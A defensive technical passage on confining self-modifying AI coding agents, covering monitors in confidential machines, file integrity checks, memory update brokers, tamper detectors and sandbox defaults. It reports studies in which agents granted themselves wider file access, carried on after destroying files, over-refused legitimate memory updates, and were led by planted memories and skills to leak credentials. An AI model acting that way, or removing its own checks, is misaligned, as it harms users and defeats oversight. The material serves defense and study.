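Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, instead solve that problem by keeping everything in one confidential machine and using the processor's privilege levels to put the monitor and the policy engine above the agents. One reason is that a separate confidential machine for each agent took about 18 seconds to start. That delay is a serious burden for a cloud service with thousands of agents, but not for someone who starts a single agent each morning. Their system also requires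 AMD server hardware, so it can't run on a laptop.

In Airlock, the agent's machine has no usable disk or network connection of its own. A request to open a file takes this route:

1. The agent's program asks the kernel of its own machine for the file.
2. A driver in that kernel places the request in memory that only the two confidential machines share.
3. The policy engine in the Airlock machine compares the path with the user's rules.
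4. The Airlock machine opens the file on its own disk and returns the contents, or refuses.

The Airlock machine likewise handles network requests by checking the destination, opening the connection itself and passing the data along. The agent receives only fake credentials, which the Airlock machine replaces with the real ones in requests to approved services. A service could still expose a real credential to the agent by repeating it in a reply.

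An agent that takes over its own kernel can forge requests, but the Airlock machine checks them like any others. The agent also cannot open another route by sharing memory with the host, because the processor's firmware blocks such sharing under a rule that cannot change while the machine runs.

#### The audit log

The Airlock machine records each policy it loads, each decision about a file and each connection. To save space, it combines the reads and writes on an open file into one record. Each record includes a hash of the one before, so a later change would break the chain of hashes. About every two seconds, the machine copies new records to a Microsoft cloud service that accepts additions but never changes or deletes old entries.

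A new encrypted web connection has to wait until its record is in the cloud, because nobody can take back data that has left the computer. File operations do not wait, so if an attacker took over the Airlock machine, records from the last few seconds might be lost, but any tampering with earlier ones would show. The log cannot prevent harm, and records from after the takeover would be worthless, but the owner could still learn a good deal from it about what happened before the takeover.

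#### What Airlock assumes and excludes

Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the agent may be malicious from the start, may control its machine's kernel and may cooperate with a malicious host. They trust the processor, its firmware and everything in the Airlock machine, and they rely on the user to write suitable policies. The engine that decides on file requests is only 552 lines long, but it runs on a full Linux kernel, so the trusted code is far too large to verify completely.

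The researchers exclude physical attacks, faults in the hardware or firmware, and attacks that only stop the system from working. The agent and a cooperating host can also still exchange some hidden signals, for example through the timing of requests. Airlock does not by itself detect when someone replaces the stored files with an older version, though the researchers have begun to add this check.

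For most owners, the more important exclusion is misuse of permitted access. If the policy lets the agent send email, Airlock will send harmful messages as well as useful ones. The security claims also rest on an analysis of the design, since Abdollahi and colleagues tested the prototype's functions and speed but did not report testing it against attacks.

#### What it costs

The design needs Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, but Abdollahi and colleagues had no access to a commercial processor that supports it. They measured speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a low-cost development board that lacks the hardware protections and imitates part of the architecture in software. Their figures are therefore approximate, and they expect the real hardware to be faster.

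They summarise the loss as under 15% for file operations and for the latency of short messages. The detailed results vary more:

| Measurement | Change with Airlock |
|---|---|
| Most file operations | At most 14% worse |
| Small writes that must reach the disk at once | 35% lower throughput, 2.5 times the latency |
| Round trip for a 64-byte message | 12% faster |
| Round trip for a 256-kilobyte message | 118% slower |
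| Socket throughput | 51–70% lower |
| Complete agent task | 7% longer, and another 4% with the audit log |

The drop in throughput would rarely slow downloads, because the slowest result was 4.1 gigabits per second and the board's network connection carries at most 2.5. The 7% figure comes from 12 tasks that OpenClaw ran six times each with a remote model. Most of the time went to waiting for the model, so a 33% rise in the time spent on local work had little effect on the total. The comparison system already ran inside a confidential machine, so none of these figures include the overhead of moving an ordinary laptop agent into one.

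### Moving the laptop agent's module

The table below compares how well the module itself would survive each source of harm. It does not cover harm that the policy permits, which no placement prevents.

| Placement | Ordinary mistakes | Prompt injection | A model pursuing its own aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's program | Good until an edit removes a check | Poor, since shell commands avoid it | Poor, since the agent can rewrite it |
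| Separate process, same user | Good, even if the agent crashes | Poor, since injected commands can stop it | Poor, for the same reason |
| Separate principal | Very good if permissions are correct | Good unless a privileged program helps | Fair, since the agent can look for kernel flaws |
| Outside a container or virtual machine | Very good, with less damage to the host | Very good if the owner shares little | Good with a virtual machine, less so with a container |
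| Separate confidential virtual machine | Very good | Very good, even after a takeover of the agent's machine | Best in principle, but untested on real hardware |

A self-modifying agent's security module should run at least as a separate principal, because under any weaker arrangement the agent's ordinary permissions let it remove the module. Separate accounts are free on any Linux laptop. An owner who gives the agent unfamiliar web pages to read, or leaves it running for hours, has good reason to run it in a virtual machine as well, where the separate accounts remain useful.

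For the running example, the change takes five steps:

1. Create one account for the agent and another for the module, neither with administrator rights.
2. Give the module's account ownership of the protected core. Let the agent read and run what it needs, but hide the credentials and the held-back test data.
3. Let the agent write to its adaptable state, and let both the agent and the user write to the project.
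4. Have a system service start the module first and then launch the agent under its own account. If the module is missing, the agent should not start.
5. Keep the agent's account out of the docker group. If it needs containers, run a rootless daemon under that account.

Leaving the core in the user's own account would be simpler, but the agent could then alter it through the project directory. The agent can write a hook there, and the hook runs with the user's permissions when she next commits a change. If the core is in the module's account, the hook can't alter it. The hook could still read or delete her private files, so she should run the project's code under the agent's account, or review new scripts before she runs them herself.

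## Protecting code, instructions and memory from tampering

The laptop agent's files need two kinds of protection. The agent never has a good reason to change the protected core, so the owner can forbid all changes to it and check that none have been made. Memory and working instructions are harder to protect because the agent has to update them to be useful. An attacker who controls the agent through prompt injection can use the same access to plant a false entry.

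### Checking a file before loading it

The built-in module's hash check failed because the agent could change the code, the stored value and the comparison. A hash check is useful only if the agent can't change any of the three. On the laptop, the approved hashes should be stored in the core, where only the module's account can write, and the system service that launches the agent should make the comparison. Before each start, the service hashes every core file and does not launch the agent if any hash differs from the approved value. The service must also be checked, and the chain of checks ends in measured boot, in which the machine records each component as it starts.

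In an ordinary hash check, the service reads and approves a file, and a moment later the language interpreter reads the file again to run it. The service would miss any change made between the two reads or after the agent has started. It also has to read the whole file to compute the hash, which is a practical problem for large files.

A Linux feature called fs-verity deals with both problems. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page, the kernel divides a file into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and hashes each one. It then hashes those hashes in groups and repeats this until a single root hash stands for the whole file. From then on, no program can write to the file, even if the file's permissions would normally allow it. Whenever the kernel loads a block from disk, it checks the block against the stored hashes, and the read fails if the block has changed.

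If the agent uses a local model with 20 gigabytes of weights, an ordinary check would require the service to read the whole file before every start. With fs-verity, the kernel does this once, when the owner sets up the protection, and can then report the file's digest (a hash that covers the root hash and the file's size) immediately. The stored hashes take up about 1/127 of the file's size, or roughly 160 megabytes here.

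fs-verity protects a file's contents but not its name or location, so an account that can write to the directory can still rename or delete the file. Any account with write access to a file can also turn fs-verity on, so finding it on does not show that anyone approved the contents. The launcher still has to compare the file's digest with an approved value, and the agent's account must have no write access to the core's directories. If the owner restores a file from a backup, the file is unprotected until someone turns fs-verity on again.

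The kernel can also make the comparison itself. Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE), a Linux feature, refuses to run a program unless it meets a written policy, for instance by having an approved fs-verity digest. The owner signs the policy, so a program that gains administrator rights can't simply load a new one that allows everything. The Linux kernel documentation page *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)* recommends the feature mainly for devices with a fixed purpose, such as network firewalls. It describes use on general-purpose computers as a long way off, partly because most Linux packages are signed but the files inside them aren't.

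Another limitation of IPE matters more for agents. The kernel checks compiled programs automatically, but IPE can check a script only if the interpreter requests it, and existing interpreters must be modified to do so. If the agent's harness consists of scripts, IPE may allow the interpreter to run without checking the harness. Script checks also don't cover prompts and memory, which are text that no interpreter runs. For the laptop, a launcher that compares digests is therefore more practical, and it can cover the core's text files as well as its code.

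### What a valid signature shows

The owner has to update a list of hashes whenever the core changes. A digital signature avoids this. The owner signs each new version with a private key, and the launcher checks the signature with the matching public key, which can stay the same for years. The private key should never be stored in the agent's account, and ideally not on the laptop at all.

A signature check alone would accept a return to a faulty old version, because that version's signature stays valid after the owner has fixed the fault. IPE prevents this for its own policies by giving each one a version number and refusing to activate a policy with a lower number than the current one. The launcher can apply the same rule to the core. To restore an earlier version, the owner can sign it again under a higher number.

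A signature shows that the holder of a key approved particular contents, but not that the contents are safe or that the holder read them. The Linux kernel documentation lists malicious authorised developers among the threats that IPE does not address. Tests of the agent's edits are needed to determine whether a change is an improvement.

This distinction matters most for skills, because they often come from strangers. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) recommends signatures from verified publishers, which would stop impostors from using a confusingly similar name and make it harder to hijack a publisher's repository. Each approval would cover only one version, so the user would have to approve every update. A milder alternative is to ask again only when an update exceeds a set size.

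A skill can also come with a signed manifest that lists what it may do. If the system enforces the list, a malicious publisher has to declare the permissions the skill needs to do harm and sign the declaration. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) points out that this leaves good evidence for an investigation. Signing does not help if someone steals the publisher's key, a problem common to all signed software.

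Signatures can also verify the source of memory entries. In *MemLineage* (2026), the program that runs the agent holds separate keys for the user, the agent and other permitted sources, and signs each entry with the key for its source. A note from the agent then can't pass as a note from the user. But if a web page tricks the agent into recording something false, the note still receives a valid signature as the agent's own. The design also relies on the program that holds the keys being trustworthy. For a self-modifying agent, that program has to be in the core, or the agent could sign in the user's name.

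### Notes that later act as instructions

Li and colleagues found that coding agents write notes and load them as instructions in later sessions. The note store has no integrity protection, and a note saved at the user level loads in every project. One false entry can therefore affect work unrelated to the page it came from.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, measured how tampering affected a live OpenClaw agent with access to Gmail, local files and a test account at the payment company Stripe. They tried to make the agent cause 12 kinds of harm, such as unauthorised refunds, with each of four models. Without tampering, the agent carried out the harmful action in 24.6% of attempts on average. This rose to 74.4% when the researchers planted false memories, and to 64.3% when they altered the files that describe the agent's rules and its owner. For Claude Opus 4.6,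 the most resistant model, false memories raised the rate from 10.0% to 44.2%.

In one case, the attack planted an address that the agent recorded as its owner's backup location. When the owner later asked the agent to copy its configuration to her backup location, it sent her credentials to that address. The agent still classed credentials as sensitive, but it treated the destination as approved by the owner. The researchers wrote all the attacks by hand for a single agent, so the percentages may not carry over to other products.

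In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) define this kind of attack, a self-state attack, as a file operation that an attacker causes the agent to perform on its own stored memory, instructions or configuration, using permissions the agent legitimately holds. They assume that the attacker already controls what the agent does but has no direct access to the machine, that the kernel is sound, and that the defences run under a separate principal, as they now do on the laptop.

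Attackers can change, add or delete content, or alter a file's permissions so that the agent can no longer read it. Making a file unreadable can be as harmful as deleting it, because some agents keep running without an instruction file they can't open. The launcher should refuse to start the agent if a required file is missing or unreadable. Small edits can also be dangerous, since changing four bytes or fewer can alter a digit or switch a setting off. Requiring new approval only for large updates to a skill can therefore miss harmful changes.

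### Why the kernel cannot tell the two writes apart

Suppose the laptop agent adds a line to its memory file recording where the user keeps her backups. The location could be the office server, which she has just mentioned, or an address that came from a web page. In both cases the kernel receives a request from the agent's account to append about 60 bytes to the same file.

Chen and colleagues express this formally. Let *x* be a file operation and π(*x*) the information about it that a given control receives, such as the account, the file, the type of operation and the size. A control that uses only this information makes its decision as a function of π(*x*). If *a* is the attacker's write, *l* is a legitimate one and

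π(*a*) = π(*l*),

then the control must allow both or refuse both. A stricter rule can't fix this, because any rule based on the same information has the same limitation.

The argument applies only to attacks that match some legitimate update. If the agent never has a reason to delete its memory file, a rule against deletion blocks no legitimate updates. The argument also does not rule out a control that receives more information, such as the text of the note or its source.

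### Five controls against six operations

Chen and colleagues tested how well existing Linux controls protect a memory file. A trusted program set up each control, and then a process running under the agent's account tried to change the file in six ways. The researchers checked the file afterwards to see which attempts had worked.

| Control | Overwrite | Append | Shorten | Replace by renaming | Delete | Reset permissions and write |
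|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only, owned by the agent | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Open | Open | Open |
| Read-only, owned by root | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Open | Open | Blocked |
| Immutable attribute | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| AppArmor | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Landlock | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

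The permission bits do not fully prevent tampering. An account that owns a file can change its permissions, so making the file read-only does not stop that account from editing it. Linux also treats deleting or renaming a file as a change to its directory, so an agent that can write to the directory can replace a file it cannot edit.

The remedy for the laptop's core is for the module's account to own the directories as well as the files, and for the agent to have no access to them. This should close the remaining gaps in the second row, although Chen and colleagues did not test it.

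The immutable attribute is a useful addition because it makes the kernel refuse any change to a file, including deletion and renaming, until an administrator clears it. It would still protect the core if someone set a directory's permissions wrongly. However, the owner has to clear the attribute before each update and remember to set it again. It does not protect against an agent that has gained administrator rights, for example through the docker group.

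AppArmor and Landlock restrict only the agent's processes, so other programs can still write to the file. They therefore suit files that a trusted program updates regularly better than the immutable attribute does.

Tamper protection can also block legitimate changes. Chen and colleagues also had the agent's account attempt a direct write that its operator had approved. The four controls other than the agent-owned file refused both this write and the attacker's. That is the desired result for the core, but blocking writes to memory stops the agent from learning.

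The test covered one file and six operations, so it doesn't prove that the last three controls block every possible route.

### Asking the agent to protect its own files

The model reads the text it is about to write, so it might be able to make the distinction the kernel can't. Wang, Tu and colleagues tested this by instructing the agent to be cautious about changing its memory and identity files and to wait for the owner's approval. They then gave it malicious requests and matching legitimate ones.

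| Model | Malicious changes made, before and after | Legitimate changes made, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.6% → 16.8% | 100% → 13.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5% → 0.0% | 100% → 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% → 0.0% | 100% → 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% → 3.2% | 100% → 10.0% |

On average, the instruction reduced malicious changes from 87.0% to 5.0%, but it also stopped nearly all the legitimate ones. Sonnet 4.5 accepted a slightly smaller share of legitimate changes than of malicious ones. The models became more reluctant to write anything, but no better at distinguishing malicious requests from legitimate ones. Part of this reluctance is obedience, since the instruction told them to wait for approval. Newer models may do better, but later text could still override the instruction.

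Skills need stricter handling than notes because a skill can contain a program that runs without the model reading it. In the same study, harmful programs hidden in skills caused harm in 77.1% to 100% of attempts, depending on the model. A security checklist was the best of three other defences the researchers tried on Sonnet 4.5, but attacks through skills still succeeded 63.8% of the time. The owner should therefore let only the module's account install skills, after tests and a review of any code they contain.

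### Protecting some settings in a shared file

The owner can't always split a configuration file that mixes preferences with permissions, because the agent's software may expect a single file. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (2026) describes a check it calls a write-time floor, which refuses the agent's changes to particular fields and allows changes to all others. The protected fields include the directories the file tools may write to, the people who may message the agent and the commands it may not run.

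This check avoids the problem of identical writes because it rejects every value the agent proposes for a protected field, regardless of the agent's reasons. One refusal message cites a case in which an agent, asked to create a file, gave itself write access to the user's whole home directory and then wrote there, with no attacker involved.

The list of protected fields has to be complete, which is difficult when new software versions add settings. The agent can also still turn on new tools, and a new tool might give it access that a protected field was meant to prevent. The operating system must therefore also limit the agent's access. The check is useless if the agent can edit the configuration file from a shell, so the agent's account should have no direct write access to the file.

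### The update broker

Chen and colleagues conclude that changing self-state should be a security decision separate from the agent's ordinary file permissions. They suggest, among other measures, an update broker, a trusted program outside the agent's control through which every change to protected state must pass. The agent could then no longer write to its memory directly and would have to request each change from the broker.

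The study proposes the broker in a few sentences and leaves the details open. On the laptop, the broker could be part of the module and run under the module's account. Suppose the user tells the agent that the project's release branch is now called "stable", and the agent wants to remember this:

1. **The agent reads its memory.** The module's account owns the memory file and its directory. The agent can read the file but not write to it.
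2. **It submits a request.** The agent sends the broker the sentence it wants to add, the reason for the change and the hash of the version it has just read.
3. **The broker identifies the sender.** It asks the kernel which account sent the request, since the agent could put any name in the message.
4. **It checks the form of the change.** The file must be on the list of adaptable files and the addition must be short. The hash must match the current version, or the agent may be working from an outdated copy.
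5. **It looks for the source.** The broker searches its own record of the user's messages and finds the one that mentions the new branch name. It does not rely on the agent's account of where the information came from.
6. **It decides.** A fact that the user has just stated can go straight in. If the sentence had come from a web page, the broker would show the user the exact text and its source, and wait.
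7. **It makes the change.** The broker saves the old version where the agent cannot reach it, writes the new one and records the request, the source and the decision in its log.

The broker can distinguish the two writes about backups because it uses information that the kernel's file permissions do not. It can read the text and find that the user mentioned the office server but never the address from the web page. The fifth step works only if the user's messages reach the broker by a route the agent can't alter, so in practice the module has to receive them first and pass them on to the agent.

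Chen and colleagues did not build or test a broker, so their work doesn't show how many attacks one would stop or how many good updates it would delay. The most serious objection is that a broker may only move the hard decision elsewhere. Matching a note to a user's message is easy when the wording is close, but much harder when the note is a conclusion the agent drew from several files, which is often the most useful thing for it to remember. If the broker asks the user about every such note, she will probably start approving them without reading, as many Claude Code users seem to do with permission prompts. If a language model decides instead, the attacker's text may influence the model.

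Even a fairly crude broker would be an improvement, because it can limit the form of a change without interpreting its meaning. It can block deletion of the whole file, reject edits to permissions and keep a copy of every earlier version. It also becomes part of the trusted computing base and reads input from a possibly hostile agent, so the owner has good reason to keep it small.

Chen and colleagues mention two alternatives. The first is an explicit update phase, in which the agent can change its self-state only at set times. The agent could collect its proposed notes during a session and submit them together at the end. The user would then have one list to review, but the agent could not use the new notes until she had reviewed them. The second is to give different kinds of self-state different authority. For example, the agent might write directly to a diary of the current task but have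 to go through the broker to change its standing instructions.

### Related designs for memory

*MemTX*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), is one of the closest existing designs to a broker. Each proposed memory entry carries its evidence, source, permissions and period of validity. The system holds the entry in a temporary area until it has been checked. Irreversible actions must wait if they depend on an entry still under review. If the system later withdraws an entry, it also repairs other entries that relied on it.

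*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, supports checking memory writes because an untrusted observation can become trusted state when the agent saves it. Some of the systems it covers store the original evidence in an unchangeable form before deriving facts from it, so the owner can trace a false fact back to the page it came from.

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lets outside material enter memory freely, but the agent cannot read or act on it until a person or another model confirms it. A second model, which has no tools, searches the untrusted material, and the main agent receives only a handle, a label that refers to an entry without revealing its text. When the agent tries to use the entry, a gate shows the person or model making the decision the exact text, its source and the user's original instruction.

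The researchers proved two properties of this design and checked the core of the proofs with Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The first property is that anything the agent passes to a sensitive tool is either text that the user typed or text that someone approved for that tool. The second concerns two runs, *r* and *s*, that start from the same state, with the same user input, random choices and schedule, but different untrusted memory. If D is the full record of what the gate displayed and decided, and B is everything the agent did, then

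D(*r*) = D(*s*) implies B(*r*) = B(*s*).

In other words, hidden memory cannot affect the agent except through what the gate has shown.

The proofs assume that every use of memory goes through PerMIT's interface, which the harness enforces. A self-modifying agent might edit the harness or read the memory file from a shell. To keep the guarantee on the laptop, the owner would have to put the interface in the core and block the agent's account from reading or writing the raw memory.

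Jiang and colleagues tested the design on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which a malicious entry lies unused in memory until a later session. With the usual memory systems and no defence, between 0% and 80% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model and memory type. When any of three language-model verifiers ran the gate, no attack succeeded against any of the four agents. Even with a gate that approved everything, only 0% to 10% of attacks succeeded, so much of the protection came from the interface itself. Every reported attack rate is a multiple of 5%, which suggests small samples. The researchers have not yet tested attackers who adapt their text to the verifier.

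The choice of verifier clearly affected how useful the agents were. The researchers combined seven abilities into a score that falls sharply if the agent loses any one of them. The agents scored between 86 and 96 out of 100 with a gate that always decided correctly, 79 to 90 when each model checked its own requests, and 50 to 80 with two small verifiers.

Approving a piece of text in PerMIT allows the agent to use it but does not certify that it is true. Each approval applies to one tool but has no time limit and is not tied to a task, so a user who approves an address for one email also approves it for later emails. To reduce confirmations, Jiang and colleagues propose sharing decisions between users. In a simulated community of 120 users, this cut the approvals each person had to give by 38%, but the risk rose when reviewers tended to make the same mistakes.

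### Detecting a change after it happens

If the agent has to keep direct write access to its memory, the owner can at least look for suspicious changes. Chen and colleagues compared several detectors on 55 attacks and 60 ordinary sessions. In 35 of the attacks, malicious text led the agent to make a lasting change. The researchers carried out the other 20 directly under the agent's account.

| Detector | What it examines | Attacks detected | Ordinary sessions flagged |
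|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Differences between file snapshots | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | System activity that matches written rules | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| Statistical model for each type of work | Size and timing of writes | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| CART | Size, timing and type of writes | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

AIDE, the Advanced Intrusion Detection Environment, raised an alarm in all 32 ordinary sessions that changed self-state and in none of the 28 that did not. It therefore detects changes very well but cannot tell whether they are malicious. CART, a decision tree trained on examples, raised far fewer false alarms, but it could assess only the 23 attacks that left a suitable write to measure, and it missed eight of those. Overall, it detected 15 of the 55 attacks, or 27%.

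Attacks are likely to be rare, so false alarms matter more than the table suggests. If one session in 1,000 contains an attack, AIDE would detect it with a probability of about 95% (52/55), but it would also flag about 533 of the 999 clean sessions (32/60). Only about one alarm in 565 would be real. A user who runs 20 sessions a day would get more than ten false alarms daily and would soon ignore them.

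CART would raise about 50 false alarms in the same 1,000 sessions. About one alarm in 78 would be real if the attack was of a kind CART can assess, or about one in 184 if the attacks were mixed as in the study. These estimates are rough because the 60 ordinary sessions came from only 20 tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is 33.3% to 73.3% for AIDE and 0% to 13.3% for CART.

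AIDE is much more useful for the core. No ordinary session should change a core file, so any alarm outside a planned update deserves attention. The owner can run AIDE under the module's account, keep its reference snapshot there, and refresh the snapshot whenever she installs a new version.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether system records could show who had made a change. They compared 21 successful attacks with 21 clean runs of the same tasks, and in all 42 the records showed which file had changed and that the agent had written to it. The records don't distinguish good changes from bad ones, but an owner who has another reason for suspicion can use them to find which files to examine.

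### Restoring an earlier version

Backups can repair damage that the other measures failed to prevent, provided the agent cannot destroy them. Chen and colleagues stored backups under either the agent's own account or a protected one. Both kinds worked after ordinary corruption, but only the protected ones survived when the attack also tried to destroy the backups. In a further test with protected storage, the researchers restored the correct contents after all eight attacks they tried, and the agent worked normally afterwards.

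On the laptop, the backup program should run under the module's account and collect the files itself. If the agent sent the copies, it would need write access to the backup store, and an attacker might use that access to overwrite good copies with bad ones.

Choosing which version to restore is harder. In the experiments, the researchers already knew which backup was clean. A real owner might discover on Friday that her agent's memory contains a false entry, without knowing when it was added. Thursday's backup may contain the entry too. Sunday's may be clean, but restoring it would discard everything the agent has learned since.

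How much legitimate work she would lose depends on what the agent does. Across 236 clean sessions, the agent changed an average of about one self-state file per session, ranging from 0.15 for coding to 2.09 for operations work, such as adjusting its own configuration. Multiplying these averages by the number of sessions in a week wouldn't give the weekly loss, because several sessions may change the same file.

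A broker's log would make the choice easier. The owner could find the request that added the false entry, remove that entry and keep the rest. She would also have to check later notes that relied on it, a kind of repair MemTX tries to automate. Chen and colleagues did not test selective repair, so for now the dependable method is to restore a version from before the earliest suspicious change and add the good notes back by hand.

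## Restricting which files the agent can read and write

The laptop agent's separate account keeps it away from the protected core and the user's private files, but the agent can still read any file that is open to all accounts and write to shared directories such as /tmp. Many people also run agents under their own account, which removes even that protection. A file policy sets narrower limits on what the agent may read and write, and the designer must choose what enforces them.

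### Lists of forbidden commands and paths

The simplest place for the policy is the harness, which handles every command before it runs. But if the owner forbids the rm command to stop the agent from deleting files, the agent can still delete them with another standard program, a line of Python or a script it wrote earlier. A complete list of forbidden commands would need to include every program that can delete a file, including programs nobody has written yet. Forbidding paths has a similar problem, because many paths can lead to the same file. The agent can reach a forbidden file through a relative path or a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another path) without using the forbidden path itself.

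A command that the list allows can also do more than its name suggests. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, describe a routine build in which a malicious dependency's build script reads the user's SSH key, which lets its holder log in to other computers, and changes the start-up file of the user's shell. No filter on commands can distinguish this build from a safe one, because the command is the same. A longer list doesn't help much. The filter in VS Code Copilot has 122 default rules in about 5,600 lines of code, and it still examines the command rather than what the command does.

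A kernel rule avoids these problems because it applies to every program's system calls and because the kernel finds which file a name refers to before allowing or denying access.

### Landlock

Landlock needs no administrator rights. The launcher can apply it just before it starts the agent, in the steps that the Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock* page sets out:

1. The launcher creates a set of rules and declares which kinds of access the set will control, such as reading, writing, creating and deleting files. Landlock refuses these everywhere unless a rule allows them. Any kind of access that the launcher leaves out stays unrestricted.
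2. It adds path rules. Each one allows some of the declared rights beneath a directory, for example reading beneath /usr.
3. It gives up the ability to gain new privileges, which closes the route through programs that normally run with higher privileges than the person who starts them.
4. It applies the rules to itself, and the kernel enforces them from then on.
5. It starts the agent. The agent and every program the agent starts inherit the restrictions.

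No process can remove a restriction once it applies. A process can add another layer of rules, and it can open a file only if every layer and the ordinary file permissions allow it. This suits a self-modifying agent, because the agent can't loosen its restrictions by rewriting its harness.

Landlock is less convenient for exceptions. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a layer grants access to a file if any of its rules on the file's path grants it. If one rule allows writing throughout the project, another rule in the same layer can't block writing to the subdirectory that holds the project's hooks. A second layer could allow writing only in the other subdirectories, but then the agent could no longer create a file at the top level of the project.

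### Bubblewrap and Seatbelt

Bubblewrap, another Linux tool, handles exceptions more easily. It starts a program with its own view of the file system. The owner lists the directories to include and makes each one read-only or writable. A later entry can override part of an earlier one, so the hooks can be read-only inside a writable project. The program can't see anything outside the listed directories.

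AkitaOnRails' *AI Agents* (2026), a blog post on confining coding agents, gives a short command that makes a few system directories read-only and the current project writable. The agent can't even list the files in the user's home directory.

The same post offers a longer script for daily use, with more exceptions. It exposes the hidden directories in the user's home directory, where programs keep their settings, to the agent, except for five that it lists as sensitive. The usual directory for SSH keys isn't one of the five, so the agent can read the keys. The script also passes through any connection to the Docker daemon, which can amount to root access. Each exception makes some tool work, but the short command is a much safer starting point.

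The macOS equivalent is Seatbelt. It runs a program under a profile that allows or denies specific operations on specific paths, and the profile also applies to any other programs the first one starts. Cursor, which makes the code editor of the same name, chose Seatbelt because containers would have limited it to Linux programs, and virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory. Seatbelt dates from 2007 and has been deprecated since 2016, although Chrome still depends on it. An owner who relies on it should therefore repeat her tests after each major macOS update.

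### A file policy for the laptop agent

Let *W* be the set of files the agent may write, *R* the set it may only read, and *C* the protected core. The policy is then:

- The agent may write a file *f* only if *f* ∈ *W*.
- It may read *f* only if *f* ∈ *W* ∪ *R*.
- *W* ∩ *C* = ∅, so that nothing in the core is writable.

For the laptop, *W* contains the project and a private temporary directory, but not the few project files that other programs run automatically, such as hooks. Those go in *R*, along with system programs, libraries, and the parts of the core that the agent has to read or run. The agent's memory is also in *R*, because the agent changes it through the update broker. Credentials, held-back test data and the user's home directory are in neither set. The launcher can check the third condition and refuse to start if any directory in *W* contains a core file.

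In the simplest of four example requests, the user asks the agent to fix a function in the project. The function's file is in *W*, so the edit succeeds whether the agent uses its file editor or a shell command.

Later, a build script from a malicious dependency tries to read the user's SSH key. The key is in neither set, so the attempt fails just as it would if the agent had tried to read the key directly. The user doesn't have to answer a prompt or even know that the dependency is malicious.

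The agent then tidies its own code and tries to remove a path check from the security module. It can read the module's file, which is in *R*, but can't write to it. The module's account also owns the file, so a mistake in the ownership or the sandbox alone would not expose the core.

The policy blocks system-wide package installations because they write to directories such as /usr. The agent can instead install a package inside the project, provided the package manager's cache is also in *W*. Any scripts in the package then run under the same limits as the agent. If a package works only system-wide, the user has to install it. Downloading packages also requires a separate rule allowing network access.

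### How agents misuse files

Zhong and colleagues were the first to systematically study how agents misuse file access. They gathered 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, covering 13 harnesses. GitHub issues made up 205 of the reports, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of vulnerabilities. They excluded duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its labels.

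Of the reports, 158 described actual harm to someone, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a flaw without demonstrating its effect. The study is more useful for learning what went wrong than for comparing risks. It can't show how often misuse happens or which product is safest, because people tend to report dramatic failures.

Of the 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks, 44% involved overwriting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. Of those with a clear outcome, 40% caused permanent loss. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as though nothing had happened, so an agent's account of a session is poor evidence that the files are intact.

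The harm reached beyond the project in 42% of cases, and the sets *W* and *R* could have prevented much of that harm. They could not have prevented the harm in the other 58% of cases, which happened inside the project, where the agent has to be able to write. The owner therefore needs a way to undo changes as well as limits on file access.

Failures of the harness contributed to 218 of the 290 reports. In 77 of them the shell avoided a rule that applied only to the file tools, and in 52 a command filter misjudged what a command would do. The comparison of six harnesses helps to explain these numbers:

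| Harness | File tools inside the project | File tools outside the project | Default command rules | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask before writing | Ask | About 150 | Optional |
| Codex CLI | Allow | Ask to read, refuse to write | 120 | On, with fallback |
| OpenCode | Allow | Ask | 10 | None |
| Gemini CLI | Ask before writing | Refuse | 75 | Optional |
| Cursor | Allow | Allow | None | On, with fallback |
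| VS Code Copilot | Ask before writing | Refuse | 122 | Optional |

Four of the six therefore ran shell commands without a sandbox unless the user turned one on. "With fallback" means the harness can offer to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox.

### Current defaults

The vendors' own documentation gives more detail on what their sandboxes allow.

| Product | On by default | Shell commands can write to | Shell commands can read |
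|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | The working directory, a temporary directory for the user, and any directories she adds | The whole computer, including credential files |
| Codex | Yes | The workspace, which includes /tmp | Apparently the whole computer |
| Cursor | Yes | The workspace and, depending on a setting, /tmp | The workspace, and more depending on the same setting |

Anthropic warns that Claude Code leaves credential files readable by default. Its sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The file tools, hooks and local tool servers run outside it, and native Windows has no sandbox. This is a serious gap for an agent that can edit its own harness, because new code in the harness would run without the restrictions. The remedy is to sandbox the whole agent, as the launcher does on the laptop.

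OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes limits on writing in Codex's default mode but none on reading. In OpenAI's *Permissions*, the recipe for a profile limited to the workspace has to add a rule against reading the rest of the disk, which implies that the default permits it. Codex recommends read-only access for folders that aren't under version control, which is sensible because the user couldn't easily reverse a bad edit.

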